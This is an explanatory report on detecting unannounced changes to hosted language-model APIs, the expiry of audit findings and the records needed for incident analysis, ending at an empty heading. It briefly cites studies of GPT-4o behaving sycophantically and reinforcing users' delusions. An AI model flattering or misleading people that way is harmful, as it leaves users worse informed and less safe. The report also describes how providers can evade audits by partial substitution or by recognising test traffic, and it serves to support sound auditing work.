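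*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT from month to month. ChatGPT's score on a reading test dropped from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The scores moved in two steps, between March and April and between June and July. This suggests that OpenAI replaced the model at those points, but scores alone can't confirm it.

### Telling a change from chance

Statisticians treat the problem as a hypothesis test. An outsider collects a reference sample of answers to some fixed prompts, and later collects a second sample with the same prompts. The null hypothesis is that both samples came from the same distribution. The outsider computes a test statistic, which grows as the samples become more different, and then the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a statistic at least that large. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.01, the outsider rejects the null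 hypothesis and reports a change.

The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. Someone who tests a model every hour with a threshold of 0.05 will run 8,760 tests in a year and get about 438 false alarms even if the model never changes, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter rule. A test can also miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it will catch a change of a given size, and without knowing the power, nobody can tell how much evidence a negative result provides. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a "null test", which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the measured difference is about zero. Researchers should then state the smallest shift that their test could have found. Kaplan notes that earlier studies of drift in deployed models, including a study of GPT-4, did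 not do this.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for language models. They collect about 10 answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the service and a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, a function k counts the positions at which both have the same token. If p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy, and q and q′ are answers from the service, the statistic is:

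MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

E stands for the average. The result is close to zero when answers from different sources match each other as often as answers from the same source do. In simulations with quantised models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical change of this kind about a quarter of the time.

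In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by a single company. All were versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the original for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the original. Perplexity failed every test, and its copy of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

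### Log-probability tracking

A one-dollar audit is cheap to run once but expensive to run every hour on hundreds of endpoints. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that compares token probabilities instead of the generated words.

Some providers return the natural logarithms of the highest token probabilities, usually the top 5 to 20, with each token of the answer. These log probabilities show how likely the other top candidates were, so a single request reveals much more about the model than the answer alone, which shows only the tokens that were drawn.

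The monitor sends the shortest possible prompt, the letter "x", and asks for one token in reply. It repeats this N times to build the reference sample and N times again later. For each token i that appears in the lists, it computes the average log probability in the first sample, āᵢ⁽¹⁾, and in the second, āᵢ⁽²⁾. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, because the true value can't be higher. With n tokens in all, the statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

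S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Rounding and changes in traffic make the numbers fluctuate from one request to the next, so the monitor can't just check whether they are identical. Instead, it uses a permutation test. It repeatedly pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, and recomputes S. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real S should be similar to the values from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the real one.

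In a made-up example, the lists contain only two tokens. The average log probability of the first moves from −0.50 to −0.62, and that of the second from −1.80 to −1.95. As probabilities, the first falls from about 61% to 54% and the second from about 17% to 14%. Then S = (0.12 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.135. If 4 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.135 or more, p = 0.004, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 reports a change. On an endpoint whose probabilities fluctuate more, many random splits would reach 0.135, and the same S would not be good evidence of a change.

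The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered variants of each. They fine-tuned some on 1 to 512 examples of real chatbot conversations, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

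| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Share of correct answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair of different models than to a randomly chosen pair of identical ones. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The 95% confidence intervals for the top two methods, log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944), overlap a lot, so log-probability tracking may not be much more accurate on average. However, it is more than 2,000 times cheaper and better at detecting the smallest changes.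 It could reliably detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024, whereas one in 16 had to be deleted for the algebra questions to detect it reliably, and half for Model Equality Testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Watching real services

The same researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers, a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

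The true number of changes is probably higher than they reported, because their test could miss small or gradual ones. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the made-up example, with an S of 0.135, wouldn't have counted. The test might also have missed a provider moving its users to a new version over a week, since no two neighbouring days would differ by much.

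Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so a customer might expect a company that hosts one to leave it unchanged. The share is high partly because the study mostly monitored companies that host open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time and for the other three changes. Their endpoints still changed less often, about 0.3 times per year each compared with 1.1 for the rest, although three changes are too few for a precise estimate.

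Monitoring found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years. This is good evidence that the company rarely changes pinned snapshots such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, at least in ways that affect the first token of a reply to the prompt "x". One of the two changes found at Azure was on GPT-4o, so the same OpenAI model may be less stable when another company serves it.

The study's main weakness is that it has no ground truth. The researchers don't know which of the 37 apparent changes were real, how many others they missed, or what the providers did. In June and July 2025, they wrote to some providers about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

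### Tests that need only text

Log-probability tracking works only where a provider returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried the 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that only 23% returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of the answer.

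B3IT relies on border inputs, which are prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied for the highest score. Suppose the two scores are equal and a small change to the weights raises one by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to only 50.5%. At a temperature of 0.01, the token becomes exp(0.02 / 0.01), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, and its share rises to 88%. Lowering the temperature therefore magnifies the effect of a small change on a near-tie. A prompt with one clear winner is useless for this purpose because a small change won't alter which token wins.

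Rounding creates many exact ties, which would otherwise be very rare. To find them, the monitor sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer as border inputs. With up to 2,000 prompts, this worked on 76% of the 131 endpoints the researchers tried. The monitor samples each border input 50 times for reference and then three times at every check. If one of the two answers disappears, the model has probably changed. On an expanded version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 for $67 a year.

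The researchers used B3IT to watch 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them, whereas the earlier survey had no such confirmation. According to the changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Developers who requested the old model by its full name, including the version number, got the new one instead.

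Other groups compare the content of longer answers. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generate hundreds of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets and measure features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They then use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the whole distribution of each feature in two samples. Testing many features makes chance differences more likely, so they divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025.

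Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a service that sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the results over time. In trials on their own server, it detected a new model, a quantised copy and different serving software at the first check after each change, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. When they monitored several hosts of one open-weight model, Kimi K2, in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's copy set off an alarm, while the copy served by Moonshot, the company that made the model, stayed stable throughout. Alarms are of little use for an endpoint that changes at every check, because it has no stable state to compare with.

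### When a provider wants to avoid detection

These studies mostly assume that the provider isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines the harder case of model substitution, in which a company sells access to an expensive model and secretly serves a cheaper one.

Some obvious checks failed even without much effort to evade them. Classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style can tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate four models from their quantised copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either, because they could usually name their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a system prompt that told them they were Llama was generally enough to change the answer.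 Benchmark scores were too close to be useful. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its quantised copy 77.84%.

Model Equality Testing could detect full substitution in the larger models, but a provider can evade it by substituting only some of the time. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, the test did no better than chance. The regression that reportedly moved 3% of ChatGPT's Pro and Thinking turns to GPT-5.5-mini would have been even harder to detect by sampling. If it affected turns at random, a sample of 15 replies would have had a 63% chance (0.97¹⁵) of containing none from the smaller model.

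A provider could also recognise a test and route its requests to the genuine model while everyone else gets the substitute. An auditor who sends "x" every hour, or the questions from a famous benchmark, is easy to identify. Auditors can vary their prompts and disguise them as ordinary traffic, but this costs more. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a company caught rerouting tests would suffer more than one that had only failed to announce an update. That risk may deter a large provider, but an anonymous reseller has much less to lose.

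The clearest evidence of substitution comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test for such services and tries it on 16 models. The test also estimates the proportion of requests a reseller has diverted. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) applies the same kind of audit to reasoning effort.

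Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users could reliably catch a provider determined to cheat. Log probabilities gave the strongest signal, but an auditor must compare them with those from a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside the company has such a copy of a closed model like GPT-5. Stronger guarantees require the provider's cooperation, for example through hardware or cryptography that can prove which model ran.

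### What an alarm leaves open

Even a correct alarm doesn't reveal the cause. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed and they had switched to another hardware supplier. A month later, B3IT detected the change at Together AI, where the company had replaced the entire model. Both would have looked much the same to an outsider, as a shift in the distribution of answers on a particular date. The size of the shift is only a rough guide to its importance, since a monitor that checks one token after the letter "x" doesn't measure medical advice or flattery. A cheap monitor is most useful for triggering a larger set of tests on the behaviour that someone cares about.

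Those larger tests can also miss changes. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest and human oversight looked normal until about 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the proportion rose. Below that 90% level, someone who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have reported no change, and the problem would have appeared when a customer turned reasoning off to save money. Kaplan deliberately induced this drift in a small model, so it is unclear how often an ordinary update would do the same.

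Providers have also been removing the features that the cheapest methods depend on. In March 2025, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock offered no log probabilities, while OpenAI offered the top 20. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there, though OpenAI's own API still allowed them. On GPT-6 Astra, log-probability tracking doesn't work because the model returns no log probabilities, and B3IT can't use the low temperature that makes near-ties sensitive. Companies can have reasons for these restrictions other than preventing detection. For instance, researchers have shown that log probabilities can leak details of a model's design.

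The providers' terms of service are another obstacle. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies and found that six restrict benchmarking in some way. Cohere prohibits it explicitly. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broader clauses against building competing products, and these could plausibly cover benchmarking.

Chat products are the hardest to test, although most of the unannounced changes people have complained about happened there. They don't return log probabilities or let users set the temperature, and they add a system prompt, a router and filters that API developers may never encounter. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used.

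*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved on the ChatGPT website and through the API names that OpenAI provides for evaluating its chat models. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through each interface, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and mania. Another AI model wrote the user's messages, and research assistants pasted them into the website by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately. When the researchers retested one of the API names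 two months later, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

Someone monitoring only the API could therefore have reported a large change that website users never experienced, or missed one that they did experience. A tester would need many ordinary accounts to monitor the website directly, because two subscribers can get different models on the same day.

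## How long do documentation and audit findings stay valid?

When a monitor detects that a model has changed, anyone who audited the model earlier has to decide whether the audit report still applies. The same question arises for a system card, a benchmark score or a scientific paper.

### Why findings expire

Findings expire, the argument goes, because a finding describes a configuration as it was when someone tested it, and providers then change the configuration. The finding applies to the new configuration only if there is evidence that the change doesn't affect the finding.

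Later changes to a model don't make an earlier finding false, but they may limit how people can use it today. If testers saw a chatbot give a dangerous dose of paracetamol in 12 of 200 conversations on 3 March, that record stays accurate, but it may no longer be good evidence of what the chatbot would do in September. TAIRC's essay *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* makes the same distinction, saying that an institution that can't identify the version it tested may report what it observed on a given date but shouldn't present it as a stable property of later versions.

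The third step is the weakest because, read strictly, it would mean that every change could invalidate every finding. Suppose a provider cuts waiting times by adding more servers of the same kind. The model still receives the same text and runs the same weights, so a finding about how often it refuses to discuss weapons stays valid. Nobody needs to repeat the refusal tests, because knowing how the fix works is enough evidence. A finding about response times would no longer be valid. The words "latency fix" in a changelog are weaker evidence, because a provider can also speed up a model by quantising it or moving it to different chips, and either can alter the answers.

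Suppose the provider adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to stop declining questions about medicines. The weights stay the same, but an earlier finding that the chatbot declined 95% of questions about overdoses is now weak evidence of how it would respond to them. Its earlier score on an algebra test probably still holds.

Retraining is harder to reason about because it can shift all the weights at once. Chauvin and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model in one domain is known to affect its answers in others. After retraining, an auditor usually needs new tests, and a quick spot check can't fully replace the original audit. If an auditor gets no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the true rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the auditor repeats only 50 of those prompts after an update and again gets no harmful answers, the new test by itself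 shows only that the rate is below about 6%.

A provider can save its customers much of this work by stating what a change affects, as OpenAI did when it fixed the image bug in GPT-6. Customers who had tested only with text had good reason to keep relying on their results.

### "Most updates are improvements"

Someone choosing a chatbot to help plan a holiday can reasonably assume that providers usually improve their models, and that an old safety finding is therefore, if anything, too pessimistic.

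It is less reasonable for an auditor, because "better" usually describes an average over many tests, while an audit finding concerns one behaviour. In the June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, the model's score on gore rose while its score on sexual content fell. Both differences are small enough that chance may explain them, but an overall label of "improved" would hide a real decline of the same size. The risk also grows with each update. If each update independently has a 90% chance of leaving a behaviour at least as good as before, the chance that five updates in a row all do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

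The provider's tests may also miss the behaviour in question, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in GPT-4o. Real improvements also make some findings out of date. If an auditor reports a serious fault and the provider then fixes it, a buyer who reads the old report will think the product is worse than it is. Providers therefore also have reason to want findings tied to a version.

Not everyone needs to retest after every update. TAIRC argues against a universal schedule and in favor of requiring more evidence when a claim is stronger or a mistake would do more harm. A casual demonstration might need only a date, while a test that supports a consequential public service may need repeating whenever the model, prompt, search source or safety filter changes.

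### How quickly a model is likely to change

The average from Chauvin and colleagues' endpoint survey, 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, gives a rough idea of how long a tested configuration lasts. If changes arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability that an endpoint goes t years without one is:

P(no change) = exp(−λt)

An endpoint audited in January would have a probability of exp(−0.86 × 0.5), or about 0.65, of having the same configuration in July. A study that compares five endpoints needs all five to stay the same, and the probability of that is 0.65⁵, or about 0.12.

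These figures illustrate the problem, but they shouldn't be used to predict what a particular provider will do. The rates in the survey vary widely:

| Provider | Endpoint-years monitored | Suspected changes | Changes per year | Chance of six months without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 | 33% |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 | 39% |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 | 65% |
| Chutes | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 | 66% |
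| xAI | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 84% |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 | See below |

The last column applies the formula to each provider's own rate. Chutes and Nebius account for half of the monitoring time, so the overall average mostly reflects those two companies. Relying on that average would make a Fireworks customer too confident and would probably make an OpenAI customer too worried.

This survey detected no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an endpoint would have an 80% chance of going six months without a change. The survey also detected no changes at Hyperbolic, another host, but Chauvin and colleagues later found a lasting change in its copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 when they monitored endpoints with B3IT.

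The independence assumption is also doubtful. Two of the survey's 37 suspected changes affected free endpoints and also appeared in the paid versions of the same models, presumably because they shared servers or software. If changes tend to occur together, the chance that all five endpoints stay the same is higher than 0.12, though it can't exceed the 0.65 for a single endpoint. The survey also followed each endpoint for less than three months on average, so a six-month figure assumes that changes continue at the same rate.

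A detected change may not affect a finding. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text. However, the survey covered developer endpoints, and chat products can change much faster. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and at that rate the formula gives an 8% chance of going six months without one.

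### Audits designed to survive a change

Some researchers have tried to design audits whose results would hold even after the company changed its model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company, such as a lender, whose model h sorts people into two classes. The auditor can't see inside the model but can send it invented applicants and record whether it approves them. The auditor also knows what kind of model it is, and so has a set H of candidates, for example all formulas that add up an applicant's details with fixed weights. The aim is to measure the gap in approval rates between two groups, a measure known as demographic parity:

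μ(h) = P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0)

The simplest method is to test randomly chosen applicants from each group. About 1/ε² queries are enough to estimate the gap to within ε, but the estimate may not hold after the model changes. Suppose group 1 has 100 possible applicants and the model approves all of them. The auditor tests 50 and correctly estimates an approval rate of 100%. If H is flexible enough to treat each applicant separately, the company can switch to a model that matches every answer the auditor recorded but rejects the other 50 applicants, so the approval rate falls to 50%.

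Yan and Zhang's method chooses queries that rule this out. After each answer, the auditor discards every candidate in H that would have answered differently. The auditor continues until the largest and smallest values of μ among the remaining candidates are no more than 2ε apart, and then reports the midpoint, μ̂. For every remaining candidate h:

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε

The company can switch to any of these candidates without making the audit wrong by more than ε. Yan and Zhang call such an estimate "manipulation-proof". In a simple case, H might contain only rules that approve everyone above some whole-number credit score. If the model rejects an applicant with a score of 640 and approves one with 641, those two answers identify the rule.

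The guarantee holds only if the new model belongs to H and gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. An auditor can check the answers later by sending the queries again, but can't check from outside whether the model belongs to H. The people applying must also stay much the same, because measures like μ depend on the population as well as the model (Ajarra and Basu, 2026, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*). A lender's fairness audit could therefore go out of date because different people started applying, even if nobody changed the software.

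Yan and Zhang show that the guarantee may also take more queries than an estimate that only has to be correct when it is made. Their best deterministic method is too slow to compute in practice, but they offer a faster randomised one that needs nearly as few queries.

Ajarra and Basu study a different kind of manipulation, in which the company falsifies its answers during the audit. Their auditor learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another without reconstructing the whole model, which also makes the model harder to copy. The company watches the auditor's running estimate of the gap between groups and may start altering answers to hide it. As long as the chance that an answer is corrupted stays below one half at each step, the auditor can still estimate the gap accurately, but needs more queries to do so. The guarantee applies to the model at the time of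 the audit and doesn't cover later updates.

Neither method is easy to apply to a chatbot. Language models with billions of weights are so flexible that their untested answers could change freely, much as they could for the untested half of the 100 applicants in the example. A retrained chatbot will also word many of its answers differently, which violates the condition that the audited answers stay the same. The guarantees suit simpler systems, such as a lending formula or a tool that screens job applications. An auditor of a chatbot mostly has to keep the test and run it again.

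### What developers disclose about versions

To know when to repeat an audit, the auditor needs the provider to disclose its changes. The best evidence on whether providers do this comes from an annual scorecard led by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators and found an average of 37 points. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported an average of 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69.

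Two of the 2025 indicators, change logs and versioning protocols, bear directly on how long a finding stays valid. All 13 companies got the point for publishing a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) did not disclose a versioning protocol, which explains how a company labels, updates and retires its models and how it tells users. Amazon had disclosed one in 2024, when it promised to notify customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose a protocol for their successors, the Nova models.

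Points are fairly easy to earn. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the criteria alongside OpenAI's answers about its o3 model. The change log point requires a version-by-version record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements". A company can meet this requirement without listing anything that got worse, and the scorers don't check whether the log is complete. OpenAI got the point for its *Model Release Notes*. It also got the versioning point for explaining its aliases and dated names, although a year later it offered GPT-5.6 Sol without a dated name. It did not disclose quantisation, so it got no point for that.

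Much of the fall from 58 to 40.69 comes from changes in what the Index measured rather than from a loss of transparency. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. The set of companies also changed. Four companies scored for the first time, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, got between 14 and 32 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the overall drop. Of these nine, IBM and Writer improved a lot, while Meta and Mistral fell steeply.

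Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies can reveal things in these reports that outside researchers would struggle to find.

TAIRC cites the fall in the overall score as a sign that competition won't produce better records by itself. That may be right, but the overall score is poor evidence about version records. Companies averaged 69% on the group of indicators that covers releases, including change logs and versioning, and only 15% on the properties of their training data. The problem with change logs is mostly that they omit information.

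### Documents that change with the model

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an early proposal by Gilbert and colleagues, described a "living document" for systems that keep learning or changing after release. The document would record what the system is meant to optimise, the assumptions behind that choice and the plan for monitoring the effects. It would be revised as the system and its effects change. A later version of the paper used Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot as its main example.

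A Reward Report would have been useful before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It records decisions that change what a model is optimised for, such as adding users' ratings to the reward, as that update did. A reader could have seen the change and asked whether anyone had tested for flattery.

The format did not become standard among large developers. None of the Index's 100 indicators requires a document like it. The closest one requires companies to describe the objectives of each training stage, and Wan and colleagues found that only about half disclosed their stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Cursor's account of retraining Composer includes some of the same information, such as rewards that went wrong, but it is a single article that Cursor does not revise with each checkpoint.

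Some system cards now cover updates to deployed models. OpenAI published one for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, and earlier issued an addendum to its GPT-5 card on sensitive conversations. Anthropic has less need to update its cards because it keeps the weights of its pinned models fixed, but a card that describes the whole system's behavior can still go out of date when the classifiers or the router change.

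Public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, have the same problem, since people often copy a score without its date or test conditions. HELM, Stanford's benchmark project, is a good example of how to avoid this. According to TAIRC, it publishes the model, prompts, metrics and details of individual runs behind its results. But a leaderboard can name an exact snapshot only if the provider has named it, and providers generally don't name snapshots of the models inside their chatbots.

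Even an exact model name can mislead if the leaderboard doesn't state which company served the model. According to Together AI's changelog, the company began redirecting requests for DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January 2026. Anyone who requested the older model from Together AI for a test after that date, and assumed they were getting that model, would have published the newer model's score under the older model's name.

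## What records are needed to find the cause of an incident?

An investigator has to work out why a model behaved as it did on one occasion, whereas an auditor wants to know how it is likely to behave. The investigation often takes place weeks after the incident, when the model has changed further. Any investigator, whether an engineer at the provider, a regulator or an expert witness, has to settle four questions.

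| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Which configuration answered? | A log entry for the request, with the time, snapshot, software version, settings and product |
| What did it receive? | The full input, including the system prompt, earlier conversation, files and tool results |
| What was different from before? | A dated history of changes that also states which users each one reached |
| Does the fault happen again? | The old weights, prompts and software, kept in a form that still runs |

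Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give an example of why the input matters. A company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to answer customers. The agent normally looks up a customer's past orders and gives personal advice, but it gives generic advice when the order system has received too many requests and refuses the lookup. An investigator with a perfect version history would find no change, because the cause was a failed lookup that only the log of tool results would show.

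### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 are a good test of this list because Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of the causes. Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. From early March, users reported that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes.

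On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic explained the change in an in-product message. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a caching bug in Claude Code. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper. This text has expired by the time a session has been idle for an hour, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to such a session. Because of the bug, the software deleted it again on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of its reasons. The deletions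 also meant that requests no longer matched the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits early. Complaints about forgetfulness and cost looked unrelated but probably had the same cause. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

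| Dates in 2026 | Medium effort by default | Caching fault | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | No | No | No |

Anthropic gives dates but not times, so a session on one of the changeover days could belong to either row.

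Suppose a programmer using Opus 4.6 complains about several sessions. On 20 March, the likely explanation is the lower effort setting, unless the programmer had set it back to high. On 30 March, it could be the lower effort, the caching fault or both, depending on whether the session had been idle for more than an hour. By 8 April, only the caching fault remains as an explanation. On 18 April, the cause is the brevity instruction. Opus 4.6's weights were the same on all of these dates, so a log with only the model's name would not help an investigator tell the sessions apart.

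The session on 12 April is the hardest to explain because none of the three changes should have been in force. The cause may have been chance, a harder task or something else. But Anthropic delivered the caching fix in version 2.1.101 of the program, so someone running an older version may still have had the fault. This is quite plausible for people who leave sessions open. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions on his computer that he had left for an hour or more, after closing dozens of others. An investigator would therefore need the version of the program on the user's machine as well as the date.

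Nobody could have built this table from the published release notes. The Claude Code changelog has entries for ten releases between 10 and 18 April. The entries for 16 April mention a new colour theme and a redesigned marker for long pasted text, but not the brevity instruction. They also announce a setting that lets users log the full text of every request and response. A user who had switched it on could have seen the new instruction in the log. Until Anthropic fixed a bug on 14 April, Claude Code could fail to save part of a session's transcript without the user knowing, for example when the disk was full.

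Even when the brevity instruction ended is slightly uncertain. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user found brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the word limits that Anthropic described, so they could both be right if Anthropic removed one instruction and left others like it. The full text of the prompt before and after 20 April would show what Anthropic removed.

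### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's tests showed that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a worthwhile tradeoff but later called the decision wrong. A record of the decision would have shown an investigator straight away that Anthropic had expected some loss of quality.

The caching fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's staff, who use Claude Code every day. Many of them were using internal builds that differed from the public one. Two things made the fault harder to reproduce. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside the company. The other was an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Finding the cause took more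 than a week. Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison estimates that he spends more time prompting in them than in new ones. Tests that used only short, new sessions would have missed most of his use.

Anthropic tested the brevity instruction for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation) and ran a broader set of tests. One test then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Across many tests, one score may drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when the score drops for both models.

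Small declines like this take a lot of data to confirm. Suppose the success rate falls from p₁ = 70% to p₂ = 67%. For a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of independent runs needed on each version is about:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to nearly 3,800 runs on each version. Running the same tasks on both versions and comparing the results in pairs can reduce the number, but an individual programmer is very unlikely to be able to confirm a 3-point drop through ordinary work.

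The three changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

### What one user's logs added

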